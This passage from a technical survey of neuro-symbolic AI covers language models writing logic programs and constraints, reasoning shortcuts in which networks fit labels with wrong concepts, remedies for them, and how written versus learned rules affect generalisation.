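| It ran out of time | 17 | 9 |
| It had no answer set | 116 | 104 |
| It gave a wrong answer set | 117 | 127 |

Revision removed 95% of the syntax errors but almost none of the errors in meaning. The number of wrong answer sets rose slightly, probably because some programs that had failed to compile now ran and produced wrong ones. The models themselves also determined when a program was finished. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 989 answers, of which 50 were wrong, and DeepSeek V3, the weakest model in the study, approved 667, of which 249 were wrong.

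Even so, the method raised average accuracy across all tasks from 51%, when the models were asked for answers directly, to 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from solving none of the largest grid puzzles to solving all of them. These models are more than a year old, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the exact rates.

Newer evidence suggests that models can reliably translate puzzle-sized problems into programs if the English description is complete. *ASP-Bench* (Szeider, 2026) contains 128 such problems, and an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all of them in every run. The agent ran its programs, read the solver's messages and devised its own tests. On the hard versions, it ran code about eight times per problem on average. Scripts that the agent never saw checked whether each solution met the requirements. Checking solutions matters because a problem can have many correct programs.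 Szeider notes that an earlier benchmark compared programs as text and so rejected three out of four correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also helped to write the problems, so their wording may suit it unusually well.

A translator can be designed so that every translation runs. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) describes one for formulas about what must happen over time. It chooses from fixed options, which always combine into a valid formula. But its accuracy is still limited by how often the right formula is among those it can produce, and it may choose a wrong one even when the right one is available.

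A correct answer doesn't prove that the program is correct. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) trained a small model to solve arithmetic word problems with Prolog. In one setting, the model did the intermediate reasoning in English and used Prolog only for the final calculation. Its answers were usually right, but its programs scored 1.6% on a measure of structure because they left out most of the logic.

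### Constraints for a neural network

A mistake in the program affects every later prediction of a network trained with it. Prompt2DeModel therefore involves the user at several points. The model first lists the concepts in the task and draws them as a graph, which the user can correct without reading code. The user then states the constraints in English, and the model translates them into first-order logic and from there into DomiKnowS code. A parser returns any errors.

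In the best settings, GPT-3.5 produced constraints without reported errors for 13 of 14 tasks, but the count covers only errors that Python or the parser could detect. Five volunteers who used the interface took an average of 20 minutes to set up their tasks, compared with an hour for five others who read the documentation and wrote the code. The error counts are now only of historical interest because GPT-3.5 is an old model.

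In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured whether language models wrote correct constraints. They gave open-weight models an English description of each of 18 tasks, including digit sums, Sudoku and driving rules, and a list of variables with their meanings. They then counted how many true/false assignments satisfied the model's formula, an expert's formula, or both. Precision is the share of assignments allowed by the model's formula that the expert's formula also allows. Recall is the share of assignments allowed by the expert's formula that the model's formula also allows, and F1 combines the two.

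For the label 8, the faulty digit rule allows all nine correct pairs and 18 wrong ones, so its recall is 1, its precision 0.33 and its F1 0.5. The version without zeros has a higher F1, 0.88, even though it makes some answers impossible. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore treat recall as especially important when the formula determines which outputs a network can give.

They report these results for the three models whose formulas they also used to train networks:

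| Model | Average F1 | Formulas with syntax errors | Tasks with a usable formula, best setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.79 | 8% | 18 of 18 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.57 | 15% | 12 of 18 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.37 | 31% | 11 of 18 |

With its best setup, gpt-oss-120b wrote formulas exactly equivalent to the expert's on 16 of the 18 tasks, including digit sums. Networks trained with the models' formulas were on average within 0.03 F1 of those trained with the expert's. The worst formula, from Qwen3 8B, allowed only 2% of the correct assignments on one task and lowered the network's F1 from 0.81 to 0.70. Another formula allowed 1.75 times as many assignments as it should have, but lowered F1 by only 0.03. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that training can teach a network to avoid the extra assignments.

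That conclusion is tentative. Results from networks trained with formulas equivalent to the expert's differed from the expert's results by up to 0.09, so a difference of 0.03 could be chance. Training also used target values for the outputs that the formula constrains. If only the sum had a label, as in the digit task, a permissive rule could do more harm. Bortolotti and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models, which would probably make fewer mistakes.

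### Rules proposed by a model and selected by data

A language model can also propose rules to be tested against examples. *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) applies this to inductive logic programming. The model receives the background facts, the examples and a list of predicates, and proposes three candidate programs. Prolog tests each program, and the model revises its proposals based on the examples they got wrong.

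Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each solved all 30 tasks, usually in the first round. Popper, a classical rule learner, also solved them all and was at least four times as fast on average. To check that the models weren't relying on familiar predicate names such as *parent*, Benterki and colleagues renamed the predicates to p1, p2 and so on. The models still solved every task but needed up to 1.7 times as many rounds.

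In this study, "solved" means that the program fits all the given examples, but such a program can still be wrong. One task was to learn the rules of a standard method for working out what the pointers in a computer program refer to. GPT 5.4 Pro found a correct rule, but when the system prompted it for a simpler version, it wrote a wrong one that also passed every test. The task had no negative examples, which are cases where a rule should not apply, and without them the tests can't rule out a rule that is too general.

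Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026), in *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, add a test for conflicts between rules. Their system extends an existing program for answering questions about images. It accepts a new rule only if the program runs, answers the current question correctly and still answers all the earlier questions correctly. In one example, a new rule worked for the current question but made the program answer both yes and no to an earlier one about a lobster.

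In one experiment, language models received programs with one operation removed and had to restore it from ten examples. With Gemini 3 Pro, the restored programs answered at least 98.9% of test questions correctly on photographs and all of them on simple synthetic scenes. On transit maps, the average accuracy for each operation was between 86% and 100%.

Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026), in *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, started from an empty file. Each model had an hour, a solver and 100 training examples to write a complete program. The table shows the average percentage of 200 new questions that each program answered correctly, over three runs:

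| Author of the rules | Synthetic scenes (CLEVR) | Photographs (GQA) | Videos (CLEVRER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 98.8 | 95.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 97.5 | 95.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 92.8 | 92.7 |
| GPT-5 | 98.7 | 41.8 | 86.7 |
| People | 100 | 77.5 | no program available |

Three of the four models did much better on photographs than the human-written program. All of GPT-5's final programs ran, but across the whole study they gave no answer to 13.5% of the questions and a wrong answer to 14%. The symbolic descriptions of the images came from the datasets' annotations, so the results don't measure errors in perception. The scoring was lenient for open questions, such as those about colours and counts, because an answer counted as correct if it appeared in any stable model. The faulty digit rule would pass that test for 3 and 5.

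Other systems learn more of the logic from data. In *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025), a model that reads images proposes rules, but the system uses only their shape, as a template. Metagol then learns the actual rule from the facts, so it can correct a proposal that has the right shape but the wrong content. In *RLIE* (2025), the model writes rules in English and judges whether each one applies to each example, and logistic regression learns the rule weights.

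### What the user still has to check

All of these methods move some or all of the work on the formula structure from the user to the language model, but only some also move the choice of vocabulary. Bortolotti and colleagues supply the variables. In Prompt2DeModel, the model proposes the concepts and the user edits them. In *ADVENT* (2026), the model invents predicates, and Prolog checks how they behave on examples. Models may also use symbols outside the allowed vocabulary. In ALBI, they used an inequality sign that was not on the list they had received.

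Symbol grounding still depends on the network and its labels, except in systems like RLIE, where the language model judges the raw text. The user sets the truth functions and the inference semantics by choosing a logical language, and this choice can matter more than the choice of model. When Ishay and Lee replaced answer set programming with a solver for classical logic, average accuracy on one set of questions about rules with exceptions fell from 93% to 36%, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

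There is now a strong case that language models remove the main burden of written rules. Models wrote complete programs within an hour, some better than those people had written, and the user can read and correct the result, unlike the weights of a Neural Logic Machine. The opposing argument is that the burden moves to the specification. More detailed descriptions raised the average F1 in the study by Bortolotti and colleagues from 0.33 to 0.46, so somebody still has to know the details. Somebody also has to check the output, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote an average of 343 rules for the photographs, while people needed 57.

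Having a language model write the rules is more useful when the user can check a program more easily than they could write it. In Sudoku, a user can recognise a valid grid even if they couldn't write the constraints. In the digit task, they can type in pairs such as 3 and 5 and see whether the program returns only 8. This test should come before training, because afterwards a wrong sum could come from the rule or from the network's reading of the images, and the user can't tell which from the task labels alone.

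## Reasoning shortcuts: right answers from wrong symbols

Testing a program on known digits before training can show that its addition rule is right. It can't show that the network will learn to call a 3 a 3. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut by two conditions:

$$\mathcal{L}(p_\theta) = \max_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}(p_{\theta'}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_\theta(C \mid X) \not\equiv p^*(G \mid X).$$

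Here 𝓛 is the log-likelihood of the task labels in the training set, *C* stands for the concepts the network predicts from the input *X*, and *G* for the true concepts. The network fits the labels as well as any network of its kind could, but its concepts are wrong.

An underfitted network fails the left-hand condition because it gets some training labels wrong. More training may help it, but no gradient pushes a network out of a shortcut. A shortcut also differs from an ordinary spurious correlation, such as a classifier that diagnoses a disease from text printed on X-rays. Data in which the text wasn't correlated with the disease would expose that classifier, but some shortcuts fit every example that could exist. Label leakage, as in SATNet, is closer to the opposite problem, because it can make a network's concepts look better than they would if it had trained on the task labels alone.

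### Three cases

**XOR.** The XOR of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Suppose the bits are images of a 0 or a 1, the same network reads each image separately, and training covers all four pairs. There are only four consistent ways to read the images:

| Reading of a 0 | Reading of a 1 | Answers for (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Fits the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | Yes |
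| 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | No |

The flipped reading is a shortcut, and no further pairs exist that could rule it out. A network that reads both images together has many more possible mappings, 256 in all, because it can turn each of the four pairs into any of the four. Of these, 16 fit the labels, and all but one of those 16 are shortcuts, according to a 2026 survey by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*.

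In the earlier task, where the first two digits must add up to the third, reading every image as 0 always works. If the training data include every valid triple, the only other reading that fits is the correct one. To see why, let r(d) be the network's reading of the digit d. Because 0 + 0 = 0, r(0) must be 0. Because 1 + 1 = 2, r(2) must be twice r(1), and continuing in this way, r(9) must be nine times r(1). No reading can be above 9, so r(1) is either 0 or 1. If the images only show digits up to 4, r(1) = 2 also works, and the network can read every digit as its double.

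**Driving.** A car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that mistakes each for the other always makes the right decision. Marconato and colleagues then reuse the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians:

| Scene | Car, correct concepts | Car, swapped concepts | Ambulance, correct concepts | Ambulance, swapped concepts |
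|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | go | go | go | go |
| Red light | stop | stop | go | stop |
| Pedestrian | stop | stop | stop | **go** |
| Both | stop | stop | stop | stop |

The ambulance's rules are correct, and the network always made the right decision in the car. The survey adds that a car with this shortcut would also give misleading explanations, for example that it stopped for a red light when there was only a pedestrian.

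### Counting shortcuts

These cases follow one formula from the 2023 paper. Let α be a mapping from true concepts to predicted ones, and let β be the user's rules, which turn concepts into a label. The number of shortcuts is

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbf{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big\} \;-\; 1.$$

The sum counts the mappings that give every training example its correct label, and subtracting 1 excludes the correct mapping. The formula assumes that the input determines the true concepts and that the concepts determine the label. It counts only shortcuts that always map the same true concepts to the same predicted concepts.

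A shortcut is thus a symmetry of the written rules, a change to the concepts that leaves the label unchanged. The more combinations of concepts lead to the same label, the more symmetries there are. If *M* combinations give one label and the network predicts the concepts jointly, that label multiplies the number of mappings that fit the data by *M* to the power *M*. Ten pairs of digits sum to 9, so the factor for that label is ten billion.

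Training data can break these symmetries. The survey gives an example with the digits 2 to 5 and two training pairs, a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 2 and a 3 with the label 5. Even if the network reads each image separately, 10 × 6 = 60 readings fit both labels. Adding two 5s with the label 10 fixes the reading of 5, and therefore of 4, which leaves six readings. Adding a 3 and a 5 with the label 8 leaves only the correct reading.

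The full digit-sum task has no shortcuts for a network that reads each image separately. Two images of the same digit d have the label 2d, so the network must read d correctly. This argument fails in the XOR task, where two 0s and two 1s have the same label. Marconato and colleagues report more generally that, for *k* images, if no two concepts give the same label when repeated *k* times, the concept error is at most proportional to the *k*-th root of the label error. For two images this is the square root, so a label error of 1% could go with a concept error of roughly 10%.

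A network can also mix shortcuts, for example by giving half its probability to each of two readings. By a theorem in the survey that covers such mixtures, a system that fits the labels perfectly must have the correct concepts if two conditions hold. There must be no shortcuts of the consistent kind, and splitting probability between readings with different labels must never make the system more certain of its answer. Probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog meet the second condition, as does semantic loss. Fuzzy systems meet it only with suitable truth functions.

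### The same shortcuts in every system

DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks treat uncertain concepts differently, but they all reduce to ordinary logic when every score is exactly 0 or 1. A network that is confidently wrong in the same way every time therefore gets the same labels from all of them, so changing the inference semantics doesn't remove the shortcut.

Marconato and colleagues tested this by training each system until they had 30 models that fitted the labels almost perfectly, using every possible combination of concepts. The table gives the share of those models that had learned a shortcut:

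| | XOR of three bits | Digit sums |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 100% | 96.7% |
| Semantic loss | 100% | 82.9% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 100% | 100% |
| All three, reading each input separately | 0% | 0% |

The usual DeepProbLog program for digit sums belongs in the bottom row because it applies the same network to every image, which protects it from reasoning shortcuts. The 0% for XOR depends on the number of bits. Flipping all three bits changes their XOR, so the flip doesn't fit, but with two bits it would.

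### Finding shortcuts with a solver

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the question as a constraint satisfaction problem. The unknowns are the concept names for the network's outputs, and the constraints come from the rules and the training data. The task has no shortcuts if only one assignment of names satisfies every constraint.

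Suppose four outputs, A to D, should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the data only provide the constraints A + D = 3 and B + C = 3. If each name is used once, eight assignments satisfy these constraints, including (0, 2, 1, 3), which swaps the names of B and C. Takemura and colleagues call a set of constraints discriminative if swapping two names in a valid assignment never gives another valid one. They prove that every shortcut-free task with as many outputs as names has this property.

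But passing the test doesn't rule out shortcuts. In the paper's counterexample, the outputs A, B and C should mean 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the output before it, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. Swapping any two names breaks a constraint, but rotating all three doesn't, so (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) are also valid. The constraints link all three outputs, so the shortcuts don't come from disconnected parts of the problem.

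A solver for answer set programs can search for all the alternative assignments. If it finds one, a repair algorithm picks an output that the alternative names wrongly, fixes that output to its correct name, and searches again. In the example with four outputs, the solver might find (0, 2, 1, 3), so the algorithm fixes B as 1. The only alternative left is then (3, 1, 2, 0), and fixing A as 0 removes it. The circular example needs only one fixed name.

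Each fixed name is a concept label for a whole output, so the repair algorithm only identifies which labels a user must supply. Takemura and colleagues tested it on eight benchmark tasks, allowing names to be used more than once. It repaired six, and the four tasks involving digits needed only one or two fixed names. A task based on real driving scenes needed 21 for its 21 outputs, and a task with geometric shapes needed eight for its eight, so for those two the repair amounted to labelling every concept.

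The algorithm failed on the other two tasks, which is puzzling. Each round fixes a new output, so fixing them all should take at most 21 rounds on one task and eight on the other, well under the limit of 100. Checking for shortcuts took at most about half a second, but the search stopped after 10,000 alternatives. Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

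### Remedies

Marconato and colleagues compared remedies on a digit-sum task with only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can then read the even digits as odd and the odd ones as even and still get every sum right, because a sum like 12 is both 4 + 8 and 5 + 7. The network read each image separately. These are the F1 scores for the concepts, in percent:

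| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy term and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

With nothing added, the scores for the sums themselves were between 85 and 99, so the labels gave little sign of trouble.

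Reconstruction adds a second network that must redraw the image from the predicted concepts. This rules out readings that merge two digits, because the merged concept wouldn't determine which one to draw. It can't rule out a one-to-one swap, which this task allows. Reconstruction is also hard to apply to real scenes. According to the survey, redrawing a pedestrian would require separating the person from the background.

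An entropy term rewards the network for using all the concept values about equally often. This discourages collapse, such as reading every image as 0, but it doesn't prevent the network from swapping digits, because the swapped digits are spread as evenly as the correct ones.

Concept labels address the problem directly. Labels for every digit would settle every reading, so the low scores in the fourth row presumably reflect partial labelling. Labels also take effort to produce, and they don't always carry over to unlabelled combinations unless the network reads each object separately. The survey describes a less laborious version in which a few labelled examples of each concept serve as prototypes, and the network classifies new inputs by their similarity to them. If the concepts form well-separated clusters, this reduces the number of shortcuts as much as full labelling does.

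On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39 to 61 but lowered its score for driving decisions from 71 to 68. An entropy term alone raised the concept score to 48. According to the survey, none of the remedies tried on these scenes prevents every shortcut.

#### More tasks or more rules

Training one network on several tasks at once leaves fewer interpretations of its symbols that fit every task. In an experiment with three pairs of digits, all three systems had a concept score of 0 when they learned only sums, between 38 and 78 when they learned only products, and at least 98 when they learned both.

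The survey illustrates this with two pairs, 4 with 5 and 2 with 3. It states that only the correct reading gives both the right sums and the right products, but swapping 4 and 5 also gives 9 and 20, since neither operation depends on order. The same is true of swapping 2 and 3, so requiring the right products reduces the 60 readings to four, not one. Adding a pair such as 2 and 4 would rule out the three wrong ones.

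A user can also add rules. In the driving task, a rule that a light cannot be both red and green would prevent the system from reading a pedestrian as a red light when the light is green, provided the training data include such scenes. Adding rules does not help in the addition task, because its rules are already complete.

#### Matrix-based logic programming

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue store the logic program as a matrix with one row per rule and give each network output its own logical atom. An extra atom becomes true whenever a constraint is violated, and training pushes it towards false. They report that the one-to-one link between outputs and atoms significantly reduces shortcuts compared with earlier systems.

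One of its test tasks has just four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the network can only answer 0 to 4, three readings fit the addition rule. The digits 2, 3 and 4 can be read correctly, as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. But instead of the addition rule, the paper's program requires a 2 followed by a 3 for the label 5, and a 2 followed by a 4 for the label 6. Those rules exclude the wrong readings in any system, whether or not it uses a matrix, so a comparison is fair only if every system receives them.

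The paper also covers a related failure, in which training has no labels for the digit 6, only the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule by never recognising a 9 in a rotated image, and then it never learns what a 6 looks like. The rule about smokers and cancer had the same weakness.

### Does assuming independent concepts make shortcuts worse?

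Many systems predict each concept separately and multiply the scores to get the probability of a combination. In the XOR task with a 1 and a 0, the labels can't decide between the correct reading and the flip. A system that recognised this would give each reading a probability of 0.5. With independent concepts, the closest it can get is a score of 0.5 for each bit:

| Reading of the two images | Honest uncertainty | Independent scores of 0.5 |
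|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the correct label, "different" | 1 | 0.5 |

The independent version can express doubt only by giving up accuracy on the label. Training therefore pushes it towards one confident reading, which may be wrong. Marconato and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by van Krieken and others that the independence assumption prevents most systems from representing this kind of doubt. One solution is to train five to ten networks that have to solve the task with different concepts, and average their predictions. The networks agree on the concepts that the labels determine, and their average is uncertain on the rest, so a user knows which concepts to distrust and which to label first. Another method uses a single diffusion model, which predicts the concepts step by step so that later ones can depend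 on earlier ones.

Marra and colleagues argue that such results don't show a limit of neuro-symbolic systems in general, because rules can link concepts, as in the burglar alarm program. For the XOR task, a user could add a fact "flipped" with probability 0.5 and make both readings depend on it, which would produce the middle column of the table.

The two sides are compatible. The assumption adds no wrong readings, and a network that reads each image separately has far fewer of them, one instead of 15 for XOR. But the assumption does worsen overconfidence, because the model's output can't show that a wrong reading fits equally well. The objection is correct about the language, but the programs people usually write do make separate predictions.

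### When training also learns the rules

A written addition rule fixes which symbol means which digit, as well as computing the sums. If training instead fills in a table of 10 × 10 entries, one sum for each pair of symbols, the network could swap 3 and 8, as in the MNIST mapping test. Images of 3 and 5 would then be read as the symbols 8 and 5, and the answer would still be right if the table gave 8 for that pair. Every relabelling of the ten digits has such a table, so 10! = 3,628,800 solutions fit equally well.

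If training covers all 100 pairs and the network reads each image separately, there are no others. A network that merged two digits, such as 3 and 8, would send two 3s and two 8s to the same entry, which can't be both 6 and 16.

A preference for short programs removes most of these solutions, because a scrambled table has no short description. But if the network reads each digit d as 9 − d, the rule "18 minus the sum" is always right and only slightly longer than addition.

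Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, don't count such relabellings as errors. They define a model as having the intended meaning if its concepts match the true ones after reordering and one-to-one renaming, and its rules undo those changes. A user can then recover the names from some labelled examples. Under this definition, even the XOR flip is harmless, whereas the survey counts it as a shortcut because the written program had already named the symbols.

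A joint reasoning shortcut is a pair of concepts and rules that fits the labels perfectly without having the intended meaning. The concepts can be wrong, the rules can be wrong, or both. Bortolotti and colleagues give an example in which the label says whether the sum of two digits is odd, and training includes every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. The network reads even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, and the learned rule subtracts the second reading from the first:

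| First digit, second digit | Correct label | Learned rule | In training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, even | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | Yes |
| Odd, odd | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | Yes |
| Odd, even | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | Yes |
| Even, odd | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | No |

With the written rule "the sum is odd", the same wrong concepts would still give the correct label for the missing pairs. A system that also learns the rule has another way to fail on new combinations. Bortolotti and colleagues observed that learned rules are often much simpler than the true ones, which leads to such errors.

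They extend the counting formula to pairs of concepts and rules, and prove that under similar conditions, a task without consistent joint shortcuts has no joint shortcuts. In their experiments, models often failed to reach the intended meaning even with several remedies combined. Concept labels can make the concepts accurate without making the rules correct. In the example above, even if a network reads every digit perfectly, 25 of the 100 table entries have no training data, and each could be 0 or 1. About 34 million tables therefore fit the data equally well, and only one is the parity rule.

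## What written and learned rules do for generalisation

A network with a shortcut can answer every training example correctly and still fail when the setting changes. Researchers nevertheless expect written rules to help systems generalise, which means working on cases unlike those in training. The argument has four premises:

1. The rule still holds in the new setting.
2. The user wrote it correctly.
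3. The network's symbols keep their meaning on the new inputs.
4. Inference stays accurate at the new size.

If all four are true, the system gives the right answer however little the new case resembles the training data. Addition works the same way for long numbers as for short ones, so a network that learned to recognise digits from short sums can also be used on long ones. It is still unclear how often all four are true. Marra and colleagues want researchers to test how much the benefits depend on the written knowledge being valid in the new setting.

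A new case can differ from the training data in three ways. It can be longer or larger, its rules can be different, or its inputs can look different while the size and the rules stay the same.

### Longer and larger instances

van Krieken and colleagues calculate what to expect from a digit reader with 99% accuracy and a perfect addition rule. Adding two four-digit numbers means reading eight images, and the probability of reading all eight correctly is 0.99 to the power 8, or about 92%. Two 15-digit numbers mean 30 images and a probability of about 74%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that one misread digit spoils the sum, which is nearly always the case.

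The measured results (percentage of correct sums) follow this calculation closely when the system applies the written rule. In the last column, a system called Embed2Sym had to learn addition as well:

| Digits per number | 99% reader, perfect rule | A-NeSI, written rule | Embed2Sym, learned addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 96.1 | 96.0 | 84.4 |
| 4 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 0.8 |
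| 15 | 74.0 | 75.9 | 0.0 |

The rule makes no mistakes at any length, so the whole decline in the middle columns comes from misread digits. Getting 90% of the 15-digit sums right would require reading each digit with about 99.65% accuracy.

#### Inference at the new size

Once a network can read digits, adding up its most likely readings takes little computation at any length. Training on long numbers is harder and usually needs approximate inference. Valentin and colleagues measured how much approximation training can tolerate by limiting the relative error in each probability. Accuracy collapsed once that limit passed about 0.6 for two-digit numbers and 0.4 for four-digit numbers. Training on larger problems therefore tolerates less approximation, but exact inference becomes too slow for them.

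Exploiting a problem's structure can remove this obstacle. *A Fast Convoluted Story* (2024) describes an exact inference method for whole-number arithmetic that handled 50-digit numbers. Every other method in the comparison timed out at that length. A classifier that reads each digit with 99% accuracy would still get only 37% of the 50-digit sums right.

Another limit is that constraints can guarantee a valid answer without making it the best one, as in the Warcraft task of finding the cheapest path. Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026), in *CASPER*, trained networks to draw the path directly, without a shortest-path solver. On 30 × 30 maps, the exact methods they tested, including DeepProbLog, ran out of time, and the approximate methods that finished drew a valid path less than 7% of the time. CASPER sets the outputs one at a time, always picking the highest-scoring value that the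 constraints still allow, so all its paths were valid. But only 12% were the cheapest, down from 79% on 12 × 12 maps. The constraints guarantee only a connected path to the goal, so the network still has to learn which terrain is cheap to cross.

#### More objects in one picture

In the digit-sum task, each digit has its own image, so a longer sum doesn't make any single digit harder to read. Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, put all the digits into one picture. They used a vision-language model, which takes images and text, with seven billion parameters. In one setup, they trained it on pictures with three digits to give the answer directly. In another, the model only read the digits and a circuit compiled from the written rule computed the answer. They also tried the circuit with a version of the model that they had trained to read three-digit pictures. The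 table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Task | Digits in the picture | Trained to answer directly | Written rule | Written rule, reader trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 3 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 99.8 |
| | 5 | 46.6 | 72.8 | 90.5 |
| | 7 | 52.0 | 60.3 | 83.8 |
| Addition | 3 | 79.7 | 54.6 | 86.5 |
| | 5 | 2.5 | 57.8 | 68.3 |
| | 7 | 1.4 | 52.1 | 53.1 |

Guessing gives 50% on XOR, so the directly trained model had learned nothing that carried over to more digits. The written rule carried over perfectly, but the model's reading of the digits did not. On addition, the system's accuracy almost exactly matched the share of pictures it read correctly. Larger versions of the model read the digits better, but when they answered directly, even the largest, with 32 billion parameters, stayed near 50% on five-digit XOR. Current frontier models are far stronger than any model in this study.

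A written program also has to cover the new input size, and the usual digit-sum program covers only two images. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* tests systems on pictures with four or five digits and sums larger than any in training, and none of the comparison systems could handle this test.

### Changed rules

Written rules have their clearest advantage when the rules themselves change. Yang and colleagues tested this with pictures of Sudoku boards. They first trained a network on 15 to 25 labelled boards to identify each cell as empty or as a digit from 1 to 9. NeurASP then looked for the most probable reading of the board that obeyed the rules. If the network couldn't decide whether a cell held a 1 or a 2, for example, a clear 1 elsewhere in the row settled the question. The table gives the percentage of boards read without a single mistake:

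| Training boards | Network alone | No digit repeats in a row, column or box | Board must also have a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 49 | 71 |
| 17 | 31 | 62 | 80 |
| 19 | 72 | 90 | 95 |
| 21 | 85 | 95 | 98 |
| 23 | 93 | 99 | 100 |
| 25 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The solver always completes a correctly read board, so the last column is also the percentage of puzzles solved. The small number of boards is less surprising given that each has 81 labelled cells, so 15 boards supply 1,215 examples, and that a computer program drew them all.

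Yang and colleagues then solved two Sudoku variants with the same network. For Sudoku-X, where the diagonals may not repeat a digit either, they added two lines. Anti-knight Sudoku forbids equal digits a chess knight's move apart and needed one line:

```
:- a(R1,C1,N), a(R2,C2,N), |R1-R2|+|C1-C2|=3.
```

As written, this line forbids too much, because the distances also add up to 3 for two cells three apart in the same row, which are not a knight's move apart. The mistake is harmless here because ordinary Sudoku already forbids repeats within a row or column, but a user who copied the line into a puzzle without those rules would get wrong answers. A third variant, Offset Sudoku, needed one more rule, and because its boards are coloured, the network also had to be retrained on 70 boards.

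A system that has to learn the rules needs many more examples than one that is given them. Yang and colleagues cite a graph neural network that reached 96.6% on Sudoku boards given as text instead of pictures, after 216,000 training examples. SATNet needed 9,000 solved puzzles to learn the constraints. More recently, *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025) reports learning the exact rules of Sudoku and two variants from solved grids. In *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints* (2024), a system trained on pictures of Sudoku boards learned 324 constraints that match the true ones one to one.

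Rules learned this precisely work on a new board as well as written ones do. To handle a new variant, the learner needs solved examples, while a user only has to write a line. But a user could also add the anti-knight line to the 324 learned constraints, so the advantage comes from having explicit rules, whether written or learned.

Changing a rule works only if the symbols mean what the new rule assumes, as the ambulance example from Marconato and colleagues shows. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling every cell.

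### Changed inputs

A written rule does not help a network to recognise a blurred 3, but it may limit the effect of recognition errors. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) measured how much in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, by comparing Scallop programs with purely neural systems that had the same image or sound network but learned the last step from data.

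Their attacks made tiny changes to the input, calculated to mislead the system. Their corruptions were ordinary defects such as blur, fog and rotation. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each system lost. Calibration error is the average gap between a system's confidence and how often it is right. Each cell gives the neural system first and then Scallop with three proofs, in percent:

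| Task | Accuracy | Lost under attack | Lost to corruption | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 98.4 / 98.6 | 8.0 / 4.5 | 37.8 / 20.0 | 1.2 / 1.2 |
| Sum of five digits | 28.3 / 96.3 | 99.1 / 10.4 | 58.4 / 47.9 | 34.5 / 3.0 |
| How many of five digits are 3 or 4 | 97.5 / 98.1 | 31.4 / 9.0 | 27.8 / 14.5 | 2.1 / 1.7 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 77.2 / 71.3 | 97.2 / 94.3 | 19.6 / 18.7 | 12.7 / 16.4 |
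| Leaf species | 86.3 / 81.8 | 60.0 / 70.5 | 30.2 / 29.7 | 6.6 / 7.5 |
| Dashed lines (Pathfinder) | 72.6 / 73.4 | 71.3 / 99.0 | not tested | 3.6 / 3.8 |
| Spoken words | 86.2 / 84.8 | 66.4 / 86.9 | not tested | 4.7 / 8.4 |

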